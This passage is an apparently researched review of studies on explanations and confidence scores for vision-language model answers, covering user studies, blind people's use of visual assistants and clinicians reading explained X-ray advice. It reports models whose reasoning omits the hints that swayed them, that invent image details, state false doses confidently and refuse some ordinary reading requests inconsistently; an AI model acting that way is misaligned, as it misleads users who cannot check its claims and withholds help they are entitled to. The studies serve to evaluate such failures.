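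Blanking out the answer options in an explanation can also remove its evidence. In another example, LLaVA, a small open VLM, correctly answers that a pair of trousers is pink and explains that the man is wearing pink pajamas. Without the word "pink", the explanation supports no particular colour, so its contrastiveness is only 0.07, although its visual fidelity is 1. A user who saw the product of the two scores, 0.07, would probably reject the correct answer.

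### Telling right answers from wrong ones

He and colleagues tested the scores on 500 questions from each of three datasets. A-OKVQA has multiple-choice questions that require everyday knowledge. VizWiz has questions that blind people asked about photographs they had taken with their phones. MMMU-Pro has difficult questions from many academic subjects. LLaVA, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GPT-4o answered the questions and explained their answers. The table shows the average score for right answers minus the average for wrong ones, averaged over the three models.

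| Score | A-OKVQA | VizWiz | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the chosen answer only (an older score) | 0.150 | 0.039 | 0.111 |
| Visual fidelity | 0.115 | 0.102 | 0.099 |
| Contrastiveness | 0.258 | −0.001 | 0.101 |
| Product | 0.301 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

The older score is roughly the numerator of the contrastiveness fraction. Comparing the options therefore added a lot on A-OKVQA, but nothing on the other two datasets. Visual fidelity separated right from wrong answers less well than the older score on A-OKVQA and MMMU-Pro. However, the measure of separation depends on how widely a score spreads, which puts visual fidelity at a disadvantage. Halving every score would halve the difference between right and wrong answers without losing any information, so a score that stays close to 1 looks weaker than it is.

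On VizWiz, the product was 0.08 higher for GPT-4o's wrong answers than for its right ones. The researchers mainly blame the answer key. For one photograph, the key lists answers such as "tall buildings" and "skyscrapers", so GPT-4o's answer, "downtown Toronto", counts as wrong. An expert reviewed 20 GPT-4o answers that counted as wrong despite having visual fidelity above 0.9, and judged 12 of them valid.

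The same check found only three valid answers among 20 from LLaVA, yet contrastiveness hardly worked for LLaVA on VizWiz either (0.041). The answer options are a likelier cause. VizWiz has none, so GPT-4o had to generate three wrong ones for each question. When the researchers replaced the original wrong options in A-OKVQA with generated ones, the difference for LLaVA fell from 0.243 to 0.112. Contrastiveness is therefore least dependable for blind people, who need it most, because their questions usually come without options.

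### What the scores did for people

For the user study, He and colleagues selected 100 questions each from A-OKVQA and VizWiz, half of which LLaVA had answered correctly. They drew 50 such sets at random and kept the one on which the scores had the lowest calibration error, which may have made the scores look slightly better than they are. Each condition had 30 online participants per dataset, who each judged ten answers as correct, incorrect or "unsure". A right judgement earned ten cents, a wrong one cost ten cents, and "unsure" changed nothing.

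These are the results for A-OKVQA, in percent. Accuracy leaves out the "unsure" responses, while the other columns include them in the total.

| Shown with the explanation | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 59.1 | 60.7 | 14.0 | 8.7 |
| Random number | 59.9 | 50.7 | 18.0 | 14.3 |
| Visual fidelity | 62.9 | 58.7 | 10.0 | 7.3 |
| Contrastiveness | 64.1 | 56.7 | 8.7 | 9.0 |
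| Both scores | 66.4 | 48.7 | 11.3 | 10.7 |
| Product | 70.2 | 45.3 | 8.7 | 9.3 |

With the product score, accuracy rose by 11.1 percentage points and over-reliance fell by 15.4. Dropping the "unsure" responses made little difference. If they count as failures, accuracy still rises by 9.7 points, from 54.0% to 63.7%.

A random number alone lowered over-reliance by 10 points, so the fall with the product score is less impressive than it looks. Judging by the percentages, participants accepted 76 of the 150 wrong answers with a random number, compared with 91 without a score. Of the 15 judgements that changed, about nine became "unsure" and six became rejections. Participants also rejected more right answers, so the random number had simply made them hesitant. Compared with the random number, the product score lowered over-reliance by only 5.4 points, and chance alone would produce a difference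 that large about a third of the time.

The gain in accuracy is better supported. Participants who saw the product were 10.3 points more accurate than those who saw a random number, mainly because they rejected fewer right answers. If the judgements were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. They were not fully independent, but each participant contributed at most ten, so a few unusual participants could not distort the result as they could in the 2020 studies.

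A supplementary study measured the effect of the explanation itself. Participants judged each A-OKVQA answer three times, first with only the question and the answer, then with the explanation, and finally with a score or a description of one. Averaged over seven versions of the study, the share of "unsure" responses fell from 71% to 24% and then to 7%. Accuracy among the remaining responses rose only from 59% to 60% and then to 63%.

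Explanations made people far more willing to decide but did not make their decisions noticeably more accurate. The explanations may have improved accuracy a little, since people probably judged the easiest answers first and were just as accurate once they also judged harder ones. The bonus applied only to the third judgement, so participants had little reason to decide earlier.

### Does calibration drive accuracy?

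The researchers showed the same numbers under different labels to test whether the wording mattered. Participants who saw the product were right 70.2% of the time when it was labeled as general confidence in the explanation, 67.5% when the label referred to visual fidelity, and 68.5% when it referred to contrastiveness. The largest difference was for the contrastiveness score, where participants were right 64.1% of the time under its own label and 69.1% when it was labeled as general confidence, and chance could explain even that. People apparently read any percentage next to an answer as the chance that the answer is right.

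If so, the scores need to be well calibrated. Expected calibration error sorts the *N* answers into groups *B<sub>m</sub>* with similar scores and compares each group's average score with the share of its answers that are right:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\,\text{share right in } B_m - \text{average score in } B_m\,\big|$$

He and colleagues compared four scores under the same label and report that calibration error explained about 60% of the variance in user accuracy.

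| Score | Calibration error in the user study | Difference between right and wrong answers (all 500 questions) | User accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.133 | 0.320 | 70.2% |
| Contrastiveness | 0.237 | 0.243 | 69.1% |
| Average of the two scores | 0.227 | 0.212 | 66.2% |
| Visual fidelity | 0.270 | 0.181 | 61.3% |

Explaining 60% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about −0.77, but with only four points, two unrelated quantities would correlate at least that strongly 23% of the time. Ranking the scores by the difference between right and wrong answers gives exactly the same order as ranking them by user accuracy. By the same calculation, this difference explains about 76% of the variance, so it may matter more than calibration.

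Good calibration may also not be enough. Half of the answers in the study were right, so a display that always showed 50% would have had a calibration error of zero without helping users tell right answers from wrong ones.

Calibration also changes with the system's error rate. On all 500 questions, of which LLaVA answered 69.6% correctly, the average of the two scores had a lower calibration error than their product (0.109 versus 0.164). On the balanced set, the product had the lower error, because multiplying two numbers below 1 gives a low number, which suits a set with many wrong answers. A designer would do better to look first for a score that separates right answers from wrong ones, and then rescale it to the error rate users will encounter.

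### Explanation or confidence

Every condition in the main experiment included the explanation, so the study can't settle whether users need only a good confidence score, though these results might suggest it.

No group saw LLaVA's own confidence either, meaning the probability it gave to the first word or word fragment of its answer. On A-OKVQA, this confidence was 0.252 higher for right answers than for wrong ones and had a calibration error of only 0.046, so it might have helped users about as much as the product did. It was much less useful on MMMU-Pro, where the difference fell to 0.055 and the calibration error rose to 0.356, compared with 0.090 and 0.144 for the product. If a developer does not reveal these probabilities, a user can ask the model to state its confidence. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) reports that VLMs' stated confidence is persistently miscalibrated,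 though less so in models that reason with images.

The strongest evidence for using words instead of a number comes from another condition, in which participants saw up to two visual claims that the checker had confirmed and up to two that it had not. On A-OKVQA, this raised accuracy to 68.6%, compared with 62.9% for the visual fidelity number. On VizWiz, where visual fidelity was the only score used, accuracy was 59.4% without a score, 64.7% with the number and 69.1% with the list of claims. Participants can tell from a percentage that something is wrong, but they need the list to judge whether the false claim matters. In the noon example, a reader can ignore a mistake about the building but not one about the shadows.

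Participants did slightly worse when they saw a list of the other options that the explanation would also fit (61.3%) than when they saw the contrastiveness number (64.1%).

### A checker that could answer the question itself

GPT-4o had access to the image, so it could have answered the questions as well as checked the explanations. It answered 91.0% of the A-OKVQA questions correctly, far more than LLaVA. A program could accept LLaVA's answer when GPT-4o gives the same one and reject it otherwise. It could go wrong only on the 45 questions that GPT-4o gets wrong. In the worst case, all 45 are among the 152 that LLaVA gets wrong, and both models choose the same wrong option each time. The program would then accept 30% of LLaVA's wrong answers and reject none of its right ones, so on a balanced set it would still be right about 85% of the time. People with the product score were right 70%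 of the time, so a user with access to GPT-4o would do better to ask it the question.

The scores would be more valuable if the model checking an explanation did not have to be stronger than the model that wrote it, and there is some evidence that it does not. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B checked its own explanations, using questions written by GPT-4o, visual fidelity was higher for its right answers than for its wrong ones, by 0.131 on A-OKVQA and 0.092 on VizWiz. Another small model, Gemma-3n-E4B, was a weaker checker. The user study did not test scores from either model.

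The balanced set also makes it hard to predict how much users would gain in practice. Leaving out "unsure" responses, participants with the product score accepted 90% of right answers and rejected 50% of wrong ones. At LLaVA's actual success rate on A-OKVQA, they would judge

$$0.696 \times 0.90 + 0.304 \times 0.50 \approx 78\%$$

of the answers correctly. Participants without a score would manage 69%, no better than someone who accepts everything. With a system that is right 91% of the time, the same habits would give 87% with the score, which is worse than accepting everything. People might learn to accept more answers from a better system, but they would have to notice that it is better, and participants in this study did not know how often LLaVA was right.

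The researchers recruited native English speakers in the United States with university degrees and did not select for blindness. The participants had not taken the VizWiz photographs and did not need the answers. A blind person who asks what is in a bottle is holding it, knows which shelf it came from and can take another picture. This might help them catch some errors that fooled the participants, so the results apply most directly to people who have only the text.

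### Are the written reasons faithful?

An explanation whose visual claims are all true can still be unfaithful if those details played no part in the answer. For A-OKVQA and VizWiz, the models first gave an answer and then explained it. This procedure does not guarantee that the explanation reflects the model's own line of thought, although He and colleagues write that it does. For MMMU-Pro, the models reasoned first and then answered.

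*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) compares the two orders in eight open VLMs. An image editor removed one object, such as a backpack, from each of several thousand photographs. The researchers measured how far the removal shifted the probabilities *p<sub>k</sub>* that the model gave to the possible answers,

$$\text{shift} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \left|\,p_k^{\text{before}} - p_k^{\text{after}}\,\right|$$

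and checked whether the model's explanations mentioned the object. If explanations are faithful, they should mention the objects whose removal matters most.

On A-OKVQA, the correlation between the shift and the mention was 0.303 for explanations written after the answer and 0.200 for reasoning written before it. The correlation was higher for the later explanations with every model on both datasets. This is surprising, because only reasoning written before the answer can influence it.

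Part of the gap may come from noise. As a control, the editor reproduced images without removing anything, and one model answered questions about the copies. When the model reasoned first, its probabilities shifted by 0.079 on average, more than half the 0.138 shift caused by removing an object. When it answered first, the shifts were 0.035 for copies and 0.096 for removals. Reasoning first therefore makes answers less stable, which would lower the correlation even if the reasoning were equally faithful. Both correlations are weak, so a user can't tell from an explanation which objects the answer depended on.

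Models can also leave out what influenced their answers. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 50 scenes in which it could correctly name a polygon's colour. When they added marks endorsing a wrong colour, the model gave that colour in 44 scenes, and its reasoning did not mention the marks in 40 of these. When a written hint endorsed the same wrong colour, the model gave it more often, in 49 scenes, but failed to mention either hint in only six. In a matched set of 40 scenes, asking the model to give evidence and mention any hints removed the remaining errors in which it mentioned neither hint, but it still gave the wrong colour in 39.

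Checking the model's claims against the image could help here. If the model writes that a purple polygon is red, a checker that is not misled by the marks will flag the claim as false, whatever caused the error.

Some models support their reasoning with enlarged crops of the image, which look like stronger evidence than words. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) replaced these with crops of the wrong region, and accuracy hardly changed. It changed much more when they introduced mistakes into the written reasoning. They suspect that training rewarded the models for including crops but not for choosing useful ones. Indrehus and colleagues' document system avoids this problem by answering from the crop alone.

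A model's stated confidence can be just as detached from its reasoning. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) replaced a model's description of the image with a different one and asked for its confidence again. The confidence hardly changed in about 40% of comparisons, and in 82–90% for a version of the model trained to be well calibrated. That version often wrote phrases like "wait" or "let me recheck", but its confidence did not systematically fall afterwards. They point out that a model can achieve a low calibration error by learning how often it succeeds at each level of difficulty, without checking whether it read the particular image correctly. Users could still use such confidence to decide which kinds of answer to trust, but not to spot a slip in an otherwise easy question.

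### True explanations of wrong answers

Even if users could check every visual claim, they would not catch every error. In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) had a VLM judge each sentence in the reasoning of ThinkLite-VL, a small model trained to reason step by step. On one test of perception, the judge found 8.4% of the model's statements about the image false, yet the model answered only 35.0% of the questions correctly. Many wrong answers must therefore have come with mostly true descriptions. The judge's ratings agreed only moderately with people's (a correlation of 0.69), so it may have missed some false statements.

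A model can also give a right answer with a false explanation. Asadi and colleagues found that leading models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks, including MMMU-Pro, when they received no images, often justifying the answer with details of an invented image. Visual fidelity would correctly mark such an explanation as false and so lead users to reject a right answer. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes training that makes models answer far less often when the image is blank or unrelated to the question, but they also decline some questions about valid images.

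He and colleagues suggest using their scores as training targets to produce better explanations, but that could make the scores less useful as a warning. Uppaal and colleagues tried something similar without training. They had a second model detect false visual statements and ThinkLite-VL rewrite them. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the detector, false statements fell from 8.4% to 1.7% and accuracy rose from 35.0% to 39.7%. With a large Qwen model as the detector, false statements fell to 2.1% but accuracy dropped to 32.0%, so a user who could not see the image would have read explanations with fewer false statements, but the answers would have been correct slightly less often.

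## Blind and low-vision people using visual assistants

In *Believing without Seeing*, participants judged answers to questions about hidden images, with only a few cents at stake on each answer. Blind people have been asking such questions out of need since at least 2011, when the phone app VizWiz came out. Its users took a photograph, recorded a spoken question about it and waited for online workers or social media contacts to reply, which could take minutes. Over four years, 11,045 people asked 72,205 questions.

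*VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018) turned 31,173 of these questions into a public dataset, with ten new answers to each from sighted online workers. The most common question was "What is this?" Others asked what the oven was set to or whether a foundation contained sunscreen. Fewer than 5% had a yes/no answer. When Agrawal and colleagues had people answer questions without the image, they earned most of their points on yes/no questions, so common sense helps a VizWiz user even less.

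Many of the photographs were useless because they were blurred or too dark, a finger covered the lens, or the label faced away from the camera. The photographers had no way of noticing these problems. For 28.63% of the questions, at least half of the workers said that they couldn't answer. For example, someone asked what kind of soup they were holding, but the picture was too poor to tell. The writers of the original VQA questions had been looking at the picture, so training on those questions did little to teach systems to decline. Three systems trained this way scored about 14% on VizWiz. Retraining on VizWiz raised this to about 47%, compared with 75% for people.

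To protect privacy, Gurari and colleagues removed about 7,300 questions from VizWiz whose photographs showed, or might have shown, things like faces, addressed letters, bank statements and prescriptions. A VizWiz score is therefore weak evidence of how well a system reads prescriptions, one of the tasks where an error can do the most harm.

### A conversation about a photograph

VLMs now do much of the work that people did when they answered VizWiz questions. Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers, added an assistant called Be My AI, originally based on GPT-4. The user sends a photograph, receives a description and can ask follow-up questions. Microsoft's Seeing AI and the app Envision also use VLMs.

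Suppose a blind man wants to heat a frozen meal. He photographs the box, and the assistant describes it as a vegetable lasagne. He asks how long to heat it, and the assistant answers eight minutes. The instructions run past the edge of the photograph, but the assistant doesn't tell him. To be safe, he turns the box and takes another picture, and this time the assistant answers twelve minutes. He knows that at least one answer is wrong but not which, so he calls a volunteer. If the second answer had also been eight minutes, he would probably have started cooking.

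### Two weeks with an assistant

Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, studied such conversations by building an app modelled on Seeing AI. Their app used GPT-4o to describe each photograph in one sentence and then answer questions. Twenty people, 13 blind and seven with low vision, used it for two weeks between October and December 2024. All had experience with similar apps. They opened the app 551 times and asked 626 questions, for tasks such as reading letters, finding a dropped earphone and checking on a guide dog from a treadmill.

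The researchers compared the answers with the photographs. They judged that 549 of the questions were answerable, and these had the following results:

| Result | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 311 | 56.6% |
| Incomplete, but nothing false | 35 | 6.4% |
| Partly false | 43 | 7.8% |
| Entirely false | 79 | 14.4% |
| Declined | 59 | 10.8% |
| Ignored or lost to a technical fault | 22 | 4.0% |

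Of the 468 answers users received, 122 (26%) were false. The paper's summary reports 22.2% because it includes unanswered questions in the total, but a user who has just heard an answer needs to know how often answers are false. On questions about text, the most common kind, 54 of 118 answers (46%) were false. Many of these errors were hard to notice, such as a wrong cooking time or a dose of 200 mg instead of 100 mg.

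The one-sentence descriptions were far more accurate, and 91.8% of them contained nothing false. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings has led models to give plausible answers instead of expressing uncertainty. That may be part of the reason, but the users' questions were also harder. GPT-4o could use its one sentence to describe whatever was easiest to see, while the users asked about what it had left out, often small print.

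The good descriptions may have led participants to trust the assistant's answers more than they should have. One participant gradually stopped checking it because it had often been right. On average, participants rated its trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5, and only 26 of 446 completed surveys had a rating of 1 or 2. One survey could cover several answers, so the 26 low ratings can't be compared directly with the 122 false answers. But the low ratings typically came from people who had found out about an error at once, by acting on the answer or asking someone, so a false answer might well have received a good rating if nobody noticed the error. For example, one participant asked whether there was blue mould on a piece of cheese, and the assistant said there was none, but a friend standing nearby saw it.

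*Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation* (Gonzalez Penuela, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an early report on the same study, notes that participants trusted the app even for advice on medical doses, although the researchers had told them not to base critical decisions on it alone. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4o, so the error rates are out of date. But fewer errors would not make the remaining ones easier to notice, and might lead more people to stop checking.

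### Checking without looking

Blind people have many ways of catching visual assistants' errors. Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 blind people in the autumn of 2023 for *Misfitting With AI*. All of them used Seeing AI, which did not yet answer questions about a picture, and seven also used Be My AI.

Several participants checked the app's answer by touch or hearing. One could feel corn on the cob through the cellophane of a package that an app had identified as ice pops or an ice cream bar. Another could tell beans from corn by shaking the can. Someone looking for a lavender shirt recognised it by the fabric when Seeing AI called it light blue. These checks work on objects the user can hold and already knows, but not on a printed dose or a picture on a screen.

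Others used context to catch errors. A participant who heard that a web address ended in "dot corn" knew that it was "dot com", and another worked out that "Heetos" were Cheetos. The older text-reading programs often made errors that were obvious when heard. But when Be My AI described the bottles in a bar, it named real brands, and the participant recognized the mistake only because, as a regular, they knew the bar didn't sell those brands.

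Sometimes users could check an answer only by acting on it. One participant, who worked at a school, asked Be My AI for the extension number of an office phone to give to family for emergencies. A test call to that number reached the school counsellor. When the participant told Be My AI that the number was wrong, it apologised. In another conversation, it called a user's white cane a hiking pole and gave the same answer when the user asked whether it might be a white cane. Because it backed down from one false answer but not the other, users can't infer much from how an assistant reacts to being challenged.

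A second app can expose an error, but it may not show which answer is right. One participant photographed a room with two apps and was left wondering whether an object was a clock or a hat. Models can also agree on a wrong answer, as when four leading models all read "cirto" as "grito". Because of such limits, many participants tried out new tools where mistakes were harmless and turned to someone they trusted when the stakes were high. Sighted help also has drawbacks, since the helper has to be available and may see private documents such as a bank statement.

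### Explaining away a wrong caption

Context can also make a false statement more believable. In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017) had six blind people go through 14 tweets with pictures captioned by Microsoft's software. The researchers warned them that some captions would be wrong, and four were completely wrong. One tweet, from Hillary Clinton, rejected the idea that the country's best days were over. Its picture showed Clinton walking onto a stage, but the caption, which came with a low-confidence warning, described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One participant reasoned that the skateboarder must be an old man, which would suit the message. She had said she never passed on a picture without asking her daughter about it, but admitted she would probably have retweeted this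 one.

MacLeod and colleagues then tested whether different wording would make people more sceptical. In an online experiment, 100 blind or visually impaired people read ten tweets with captions. The wording stressed either the chance that the caption was right ("There's an 80% chance that's a cat") or the chance that it was wrong ("There's a 20% chance I'm wrong"), and gave that chance in either numbers or words. Each participant saw only one of the four versions.

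The four captions that fitted their tweets badly were all wrong. Participants trusted these captions less when the wording stressed the chance of error (an average of 1.8 instead of 2.0 on a three-point scale). They also found them less helpful for understanding the picture (3.4 instead of 3.8 out of 5). It made no significant difference whether the confidence was given as a number or in words, and no version changed people's trust in the captions overall.

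The difference in trust is small, and the analysis treats the ratings as 400 independent observations although they came from 100 people. If one person's four ratings have a correlation of *ρ*, the test statistic *Z* shrinks to roughly

$$\frac{Z}{\sqrt{1+3\rho}}$$

For trust, *Z* was 3.37, which stays above the usual threshold of 1.96 unless *ρ* exceeds about 0.65, so the result is fairly safe. But the two kinds of wording differed in more than emphasis. At the lowest level of confidence, one began "I'm only sort of confident" and the other began "I have absolutely no idea", a much blunter warning.

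MacLeod and colleagues recommend stressing the chance of error, partly because it also made captions that fitted their tweets seem more helpful (4.0 instead of 3.8). This second result would not be statistically significant if *ρ* were above 0.15, and it may not be an improvement, because at least two of the four well-fitting captions were wrong. One, for a tweet about wildlife photographs, described a swimming bear, but the picture showed two otters. Another mentioned broccoli where there was pasta with pesto and basil. Stressing the chance of error seems to have made people rely more on whether a caption fitted its tweet. That helps them doubt a wrong caption that doesn't fit, such as the one about the skateboarder, but it also makes a wrong caption that fits, such as the one about the bear, more believable.

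The confidence figures were also sometimes badly wrong. The software gave a 98% chance that a picture of an alligator on a golf course showed a horse. No wording can correct for a number like that, and the wording meant to stress the chance of error read "There's no way I'm wrong about this."

### Admitting that there is no answer

When a photograph doesn't contain the answer to a question, the most useful reply is to say so. Huh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People*, studied how often people and models do this. They took 600 VizWiz questions, 230 of them unanswerable, and collected long answers from six VLMs and 20 people experienced in describing images for blind people. A program based on GPT-4 labelled each sentence by its function, almost as consistently as human labellers. The table shows the percentage of answers that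 contained each kind of sentence, first for answerable and then for unanswerable questions.

| Who answered | Admission of failure | Explanation | Suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 6 / 56 | 35 / 58 | 6 / 27 |
| GPT-4V | 38 / 59 | 69 / 84 | 35 / 63 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 11 / 42 | 14 / 37 | 4 / 13 |
| LLaVA | 2 / 14 | 11 / 24 | 2 / 15 |
| Gemini | 2 / 14 | 5 / 11 | 2 / 7 |

LLaVA and Gemini hardly ever admitted failure, so a user would have received a confident answer to most of the unanswerable questions. GPT-4V admitted failure about as often as the experts did when a question was unanswerable, but it also did so on more than a third of the answerable ones. If a user hears such an admission, the probability that the question really is unanswerable is

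$$\frac{0.383 \times 0.59}{0.383 \times 0.59 + 0.617 \times 0.38} \approx 49\%$$

for GPT-4V, where 0.383 is the share of unanswerable questions. For an expert it is 85%. Huh and colleagues also report a separate figure of 82% for how many unanswerable questions GPT-4 declined, but even this would raise the probability only to 57% if the false alarms stayed the same. They found that telling models to decline when unsure reduces invented answers. These models are old, but anyone testing a new one needs to count both kinds of mistake, because a model can decline every unanswerable question simply by declining everything.

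Experts and GPT-4V often admitted that they couldn't read a label but guessed what the product was in the same reply, for example by saying that the colour suggested a jar of pasta sauce. That guess may be enough for someone holding the jar.

In the diary study, GPT-4o often declined for reasons unrelated to the quality of the photograph. Most of its refusals to read text concerned material it treated as private, though it did this inconsistently: it refused to read the details on one participant's envelope but read out another's letter about his salary. It tended to answer even when text was illegible. Users therefore could tell little from a refusal about whether a better photograph would help, and they could not assume text was legible because GPT-4o had answered.

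Huh and colleagues also had blind and sighted people rate answers with and without access to the image, giving the blind raters a written description instead. Blind raters found wrong answers more plausible than sighted raters did, and were less tolerant of irrelevant details. Huh and colleagues conclude that sighted people who can't see the image are a poor substitute for blind users. The experiments with hidden images may therefore understate how often blind people accept a wrong answer. They could also overstate it, because in everyday life people can feel, smell or shake the thing they are asking about, while the raters had only text.

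### Explanations a blind person can use

A totally blind person cannot check a reason that cites visual details, such as a blue label, though it may help someone who can still make out colours. Such a reason can also make a wrong answer sound better supported. An explanation is more useful if it tells the person something they can do. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues give the example of an assistant that is moderately confident some fruit is ripe and advises the user to check its softness and smell. It would have been similarly useful to tell the man with the lasagne that the instructions ran off the left edge of the picture.

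Participants in both the diary study and the interviews asked for this second kind of help. Seeing AI announces which edges of a document are in view, but users must work out which way to move the phone and how far. Participants would rather be told where to move it, or to rotate a bottle they are photographing. One interviewee pointed out that it is hard to know whether a bad answer comes from the software or from one's own photograph. GPT-4V made suggestions, such as how to take a better picture, in 63% of its answers to unanswerable questions, more than twice as often as the experts did. Huh and colleagues did not test whether following these suggestions led to better photographs.

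Interviewees disagreed about confidence ratings. Some thought a low percentage would save time because they would know to find a human reader. One wanted to know which part of a document was doubtful, since a single rating for a whole page does not show which line was misread. Another doubted that a program could rate its own accuracy without the original to compare against, and one was too busy to care why an app had failed. In the diary study, participants who discussed uncertainty mostly wanted a best guess with a caveat instead of a refusal.

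The most direct evidence that blind people can use such information comes from Chen and colleagues. Their 15 participants found several times more errors when they were told where nine descriptions of an image disagreed. Fourteen preferred this to a single description, and 11 liked the summary of agreements and disagreements best. People can notice a disagreement without sight, and it shows which claim is in doubt. It can also reveal that a question has no firm answer. In one case, Gemini replied that some clothes didn't really match, but when the user asked whether they went well together, it called them a fairly standard casual combination.

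Any such addition takes time to hear, because a screen reader reads everything aloud in order. Participants in the diary study asked no follow-up question in about a third of their entries, sometimes because they only needed a quick overview or didn't want to talk to a phone in public. One participant, a paralympic athlete, preferred other apps because they gave her more information with less prompting. She probably wouldn't listen to nine descriptions to find out which machine was free at the gym, but she might to find out the dose on a medicine bottle.

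## Clinicians reading chest X-rays with explained AI advice (2024)

Unlike a blind person, who cannot compare an explanation with the picture, a junior doctor can see the whole chest X-ray but may not know whether a hazy patch means pneumonia. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested how explanations affect such users. Their 85 participants ranged from medical students to doctors training as radiologists, and most had studied or worked in the United Kingdom or Romania. The researchers excluded specialist radiologists because they wanted people who could judge an X-ray but would still pay attention to the advice.

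### One finding per X-ray

In each case, participants saw an X-ray, some information about the patient and a single finding suggested by the AI, such as pneumonia. They rated the finding as not present, maybe present or definitely present. Each person judged 20 cases in each of four conditions: no explanation, a Grad-CAM heat map, a text explanation, or both. The researchers told participants that each condition used a different AI, although the same network made all the suggestions. Participants received a voucher worth about $38, and the best-performing fifth received double.

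Participants could not ask follow-up questions or choose which finding to discuss. The task was a single-answer version of VQA, in which the system always answered yes to a question like "Does this X-ray show pneumonia?" and the doctor decided whether to believe it. All the system's errors were therefore false alarms, so the study can't show what happens when a system overlooks a disease. The study also had no condition without AI advice, so we don't know whether the teams did better than the participants would have alone.

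### Rating the explanation separately from the advice

Three experienced radiologists examined 160 cases and decided by majority vote whether the suggested finding was present. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how much correct information the heat map, the text and the two together contained. The researchers then chose 80 cases so that the advice was right in 70% of them and the explanations covered the whole range of quality.

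Wrong advice can come with a correct explanation. For example, a system might accurately describe a hazy area at the base of the left lung but wrongly attribute it to pneumonia. When the advice was wrong, the radiologists rated whether the explanation pointed to signs that would be relevant to the suggested finding. Their ratings concern the X-ray, so they don't show whether an explanation reflects how the network reached its advice.

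The table shows what stood out in each combination, with explanations divided at the median rating.

| Advice | Explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Right | More correct | Participants were most confident, choosing "definitely" over "maybe" most often |
| Right | Less correct | Accuracy with text alone was 6.6 points higher than with heat maps and 5.7 points higher than with both |
| Wrong | More correct | Participants with text alone agreed with the advice 10.1 points more often than those without an explanation |
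| Wrong | Less correct | Participants who rejected the advice found heat maps more useful the worse the maps were |

The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often participants chose "definitely" over "maybe".

### More agreement with right and wrong advice

Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly among the four conditions. But when the advice was wrong, participants with text alone were 7.3 points less accurate than those with both explanations and 6.2 points less accurate than those with heat maps. With text alone, participants agreed with the AI in 67.3% of all cases, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions.

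These figures suggest that text made participants more willing to agree without making them better at telling right advice from wrong. Let *h* be the share of right advice that participants accept and *g* the share of wrong advice they accept. With advice that is right 70% of the time,

$$\text{agreement} = 0.7h + 0.3g, \qquad \text{accuracy} = 0.7h + 0.3(1-g)$$

If text raised agreement by 3.5 points and left accuracy unchanged, *h* must have risen by 2.5 points and *g* by 5.8. As with suspicion in the 2020 study, the effect of such a shift on average accuracy depends on how often the system is right, but even a better average doesn't help patients who are treated for diseases they don't have.

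Kayser and colleagues avoided a weakness of the 2020 studies by allowing for differences among participants and images. In their analysis, the probability *p<sub>ij</sub>* that participant *i* judges image *j* correctly follows

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = F_{ij} + u_i + v_j$$

where *F<sub>ij</sub>* depends on the advice and the explanation, *u<sub>i</sub>* on the participant's skill and *v<sub>j</sub>* on how easy the image is. The images varied far more than the people. Starting from 75% accuracy, a participant one standard deviation better than average would reach 79%, while an image one standard deviation easier than average would raise accuracy to 84%.

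This matters because only 24 of the 80 X-rays came with wrong advice, and only some of those had well-rated text. If an explanation correctly points to signs of pneumonia, the X-ray itself probably looks like pneumonia, so participants might have agreed anyway. The comparison with no explanation allows for this only roughly, because images shown without explanations have no rating. The researchers grouped those images by the average rating of the explanations in the other three conditions, which gives a slightly different set of images. Some of the 10.1 points may reflect that difference.

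The researchers also made many comparisons, and some effects were no longer significant after they corrected for this. The concern is greatest for the results for text alone, since most of their *p*-values are reported only as below 0.05.

### Why text may persuade more than a heat map

Kayser and colleagues suggest that text explanations sound assertive and human. The explanations in their study also had a familiar style, because the network learned to write from sentences in radiologists' reports, which give the location, size and severity of what they describe. Doctors who are not radiologists act on such reports every day. But the network chose each finding first and then wrote text to go with it, so the style was the same whether the finding was right or wrong.

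The two kinds of explanation also differ in how easily a user can notice a bad one. A heat map that highlights the shoulder is an obviously poor reason to diagnose pneumonia. A sentence about a faint opacity behind the heart might be just as wrong, but a junior doctor who looks there may not be sure, or may begin to see it. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes beginning to see the feature as anchoring, in which naming a feature changes how people interpret an ambiguous picture. In one of its examples, the AI mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, and its explanation stated that one half of the mole did not match the other. The mole was somewhat irregular, so a layperson who looked would have found some support for the claim.

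Xu and colleagues tested how well 623 laypeople could distinguish moles from melanomas. Correct AI advice raised their accuracy by 13.4 points with text explanations and 9.5 with heat maps, while wrong advice lowered it by 21.1 and 15.3 points. Kayser and colleagues found a similar pattern among their participants. Because the AI was right in 10 of every 12 cases, average accuracy still rose, by 7.7 points with text and 5.5 with heat maps. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two types of explanation.

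### What the combination changed

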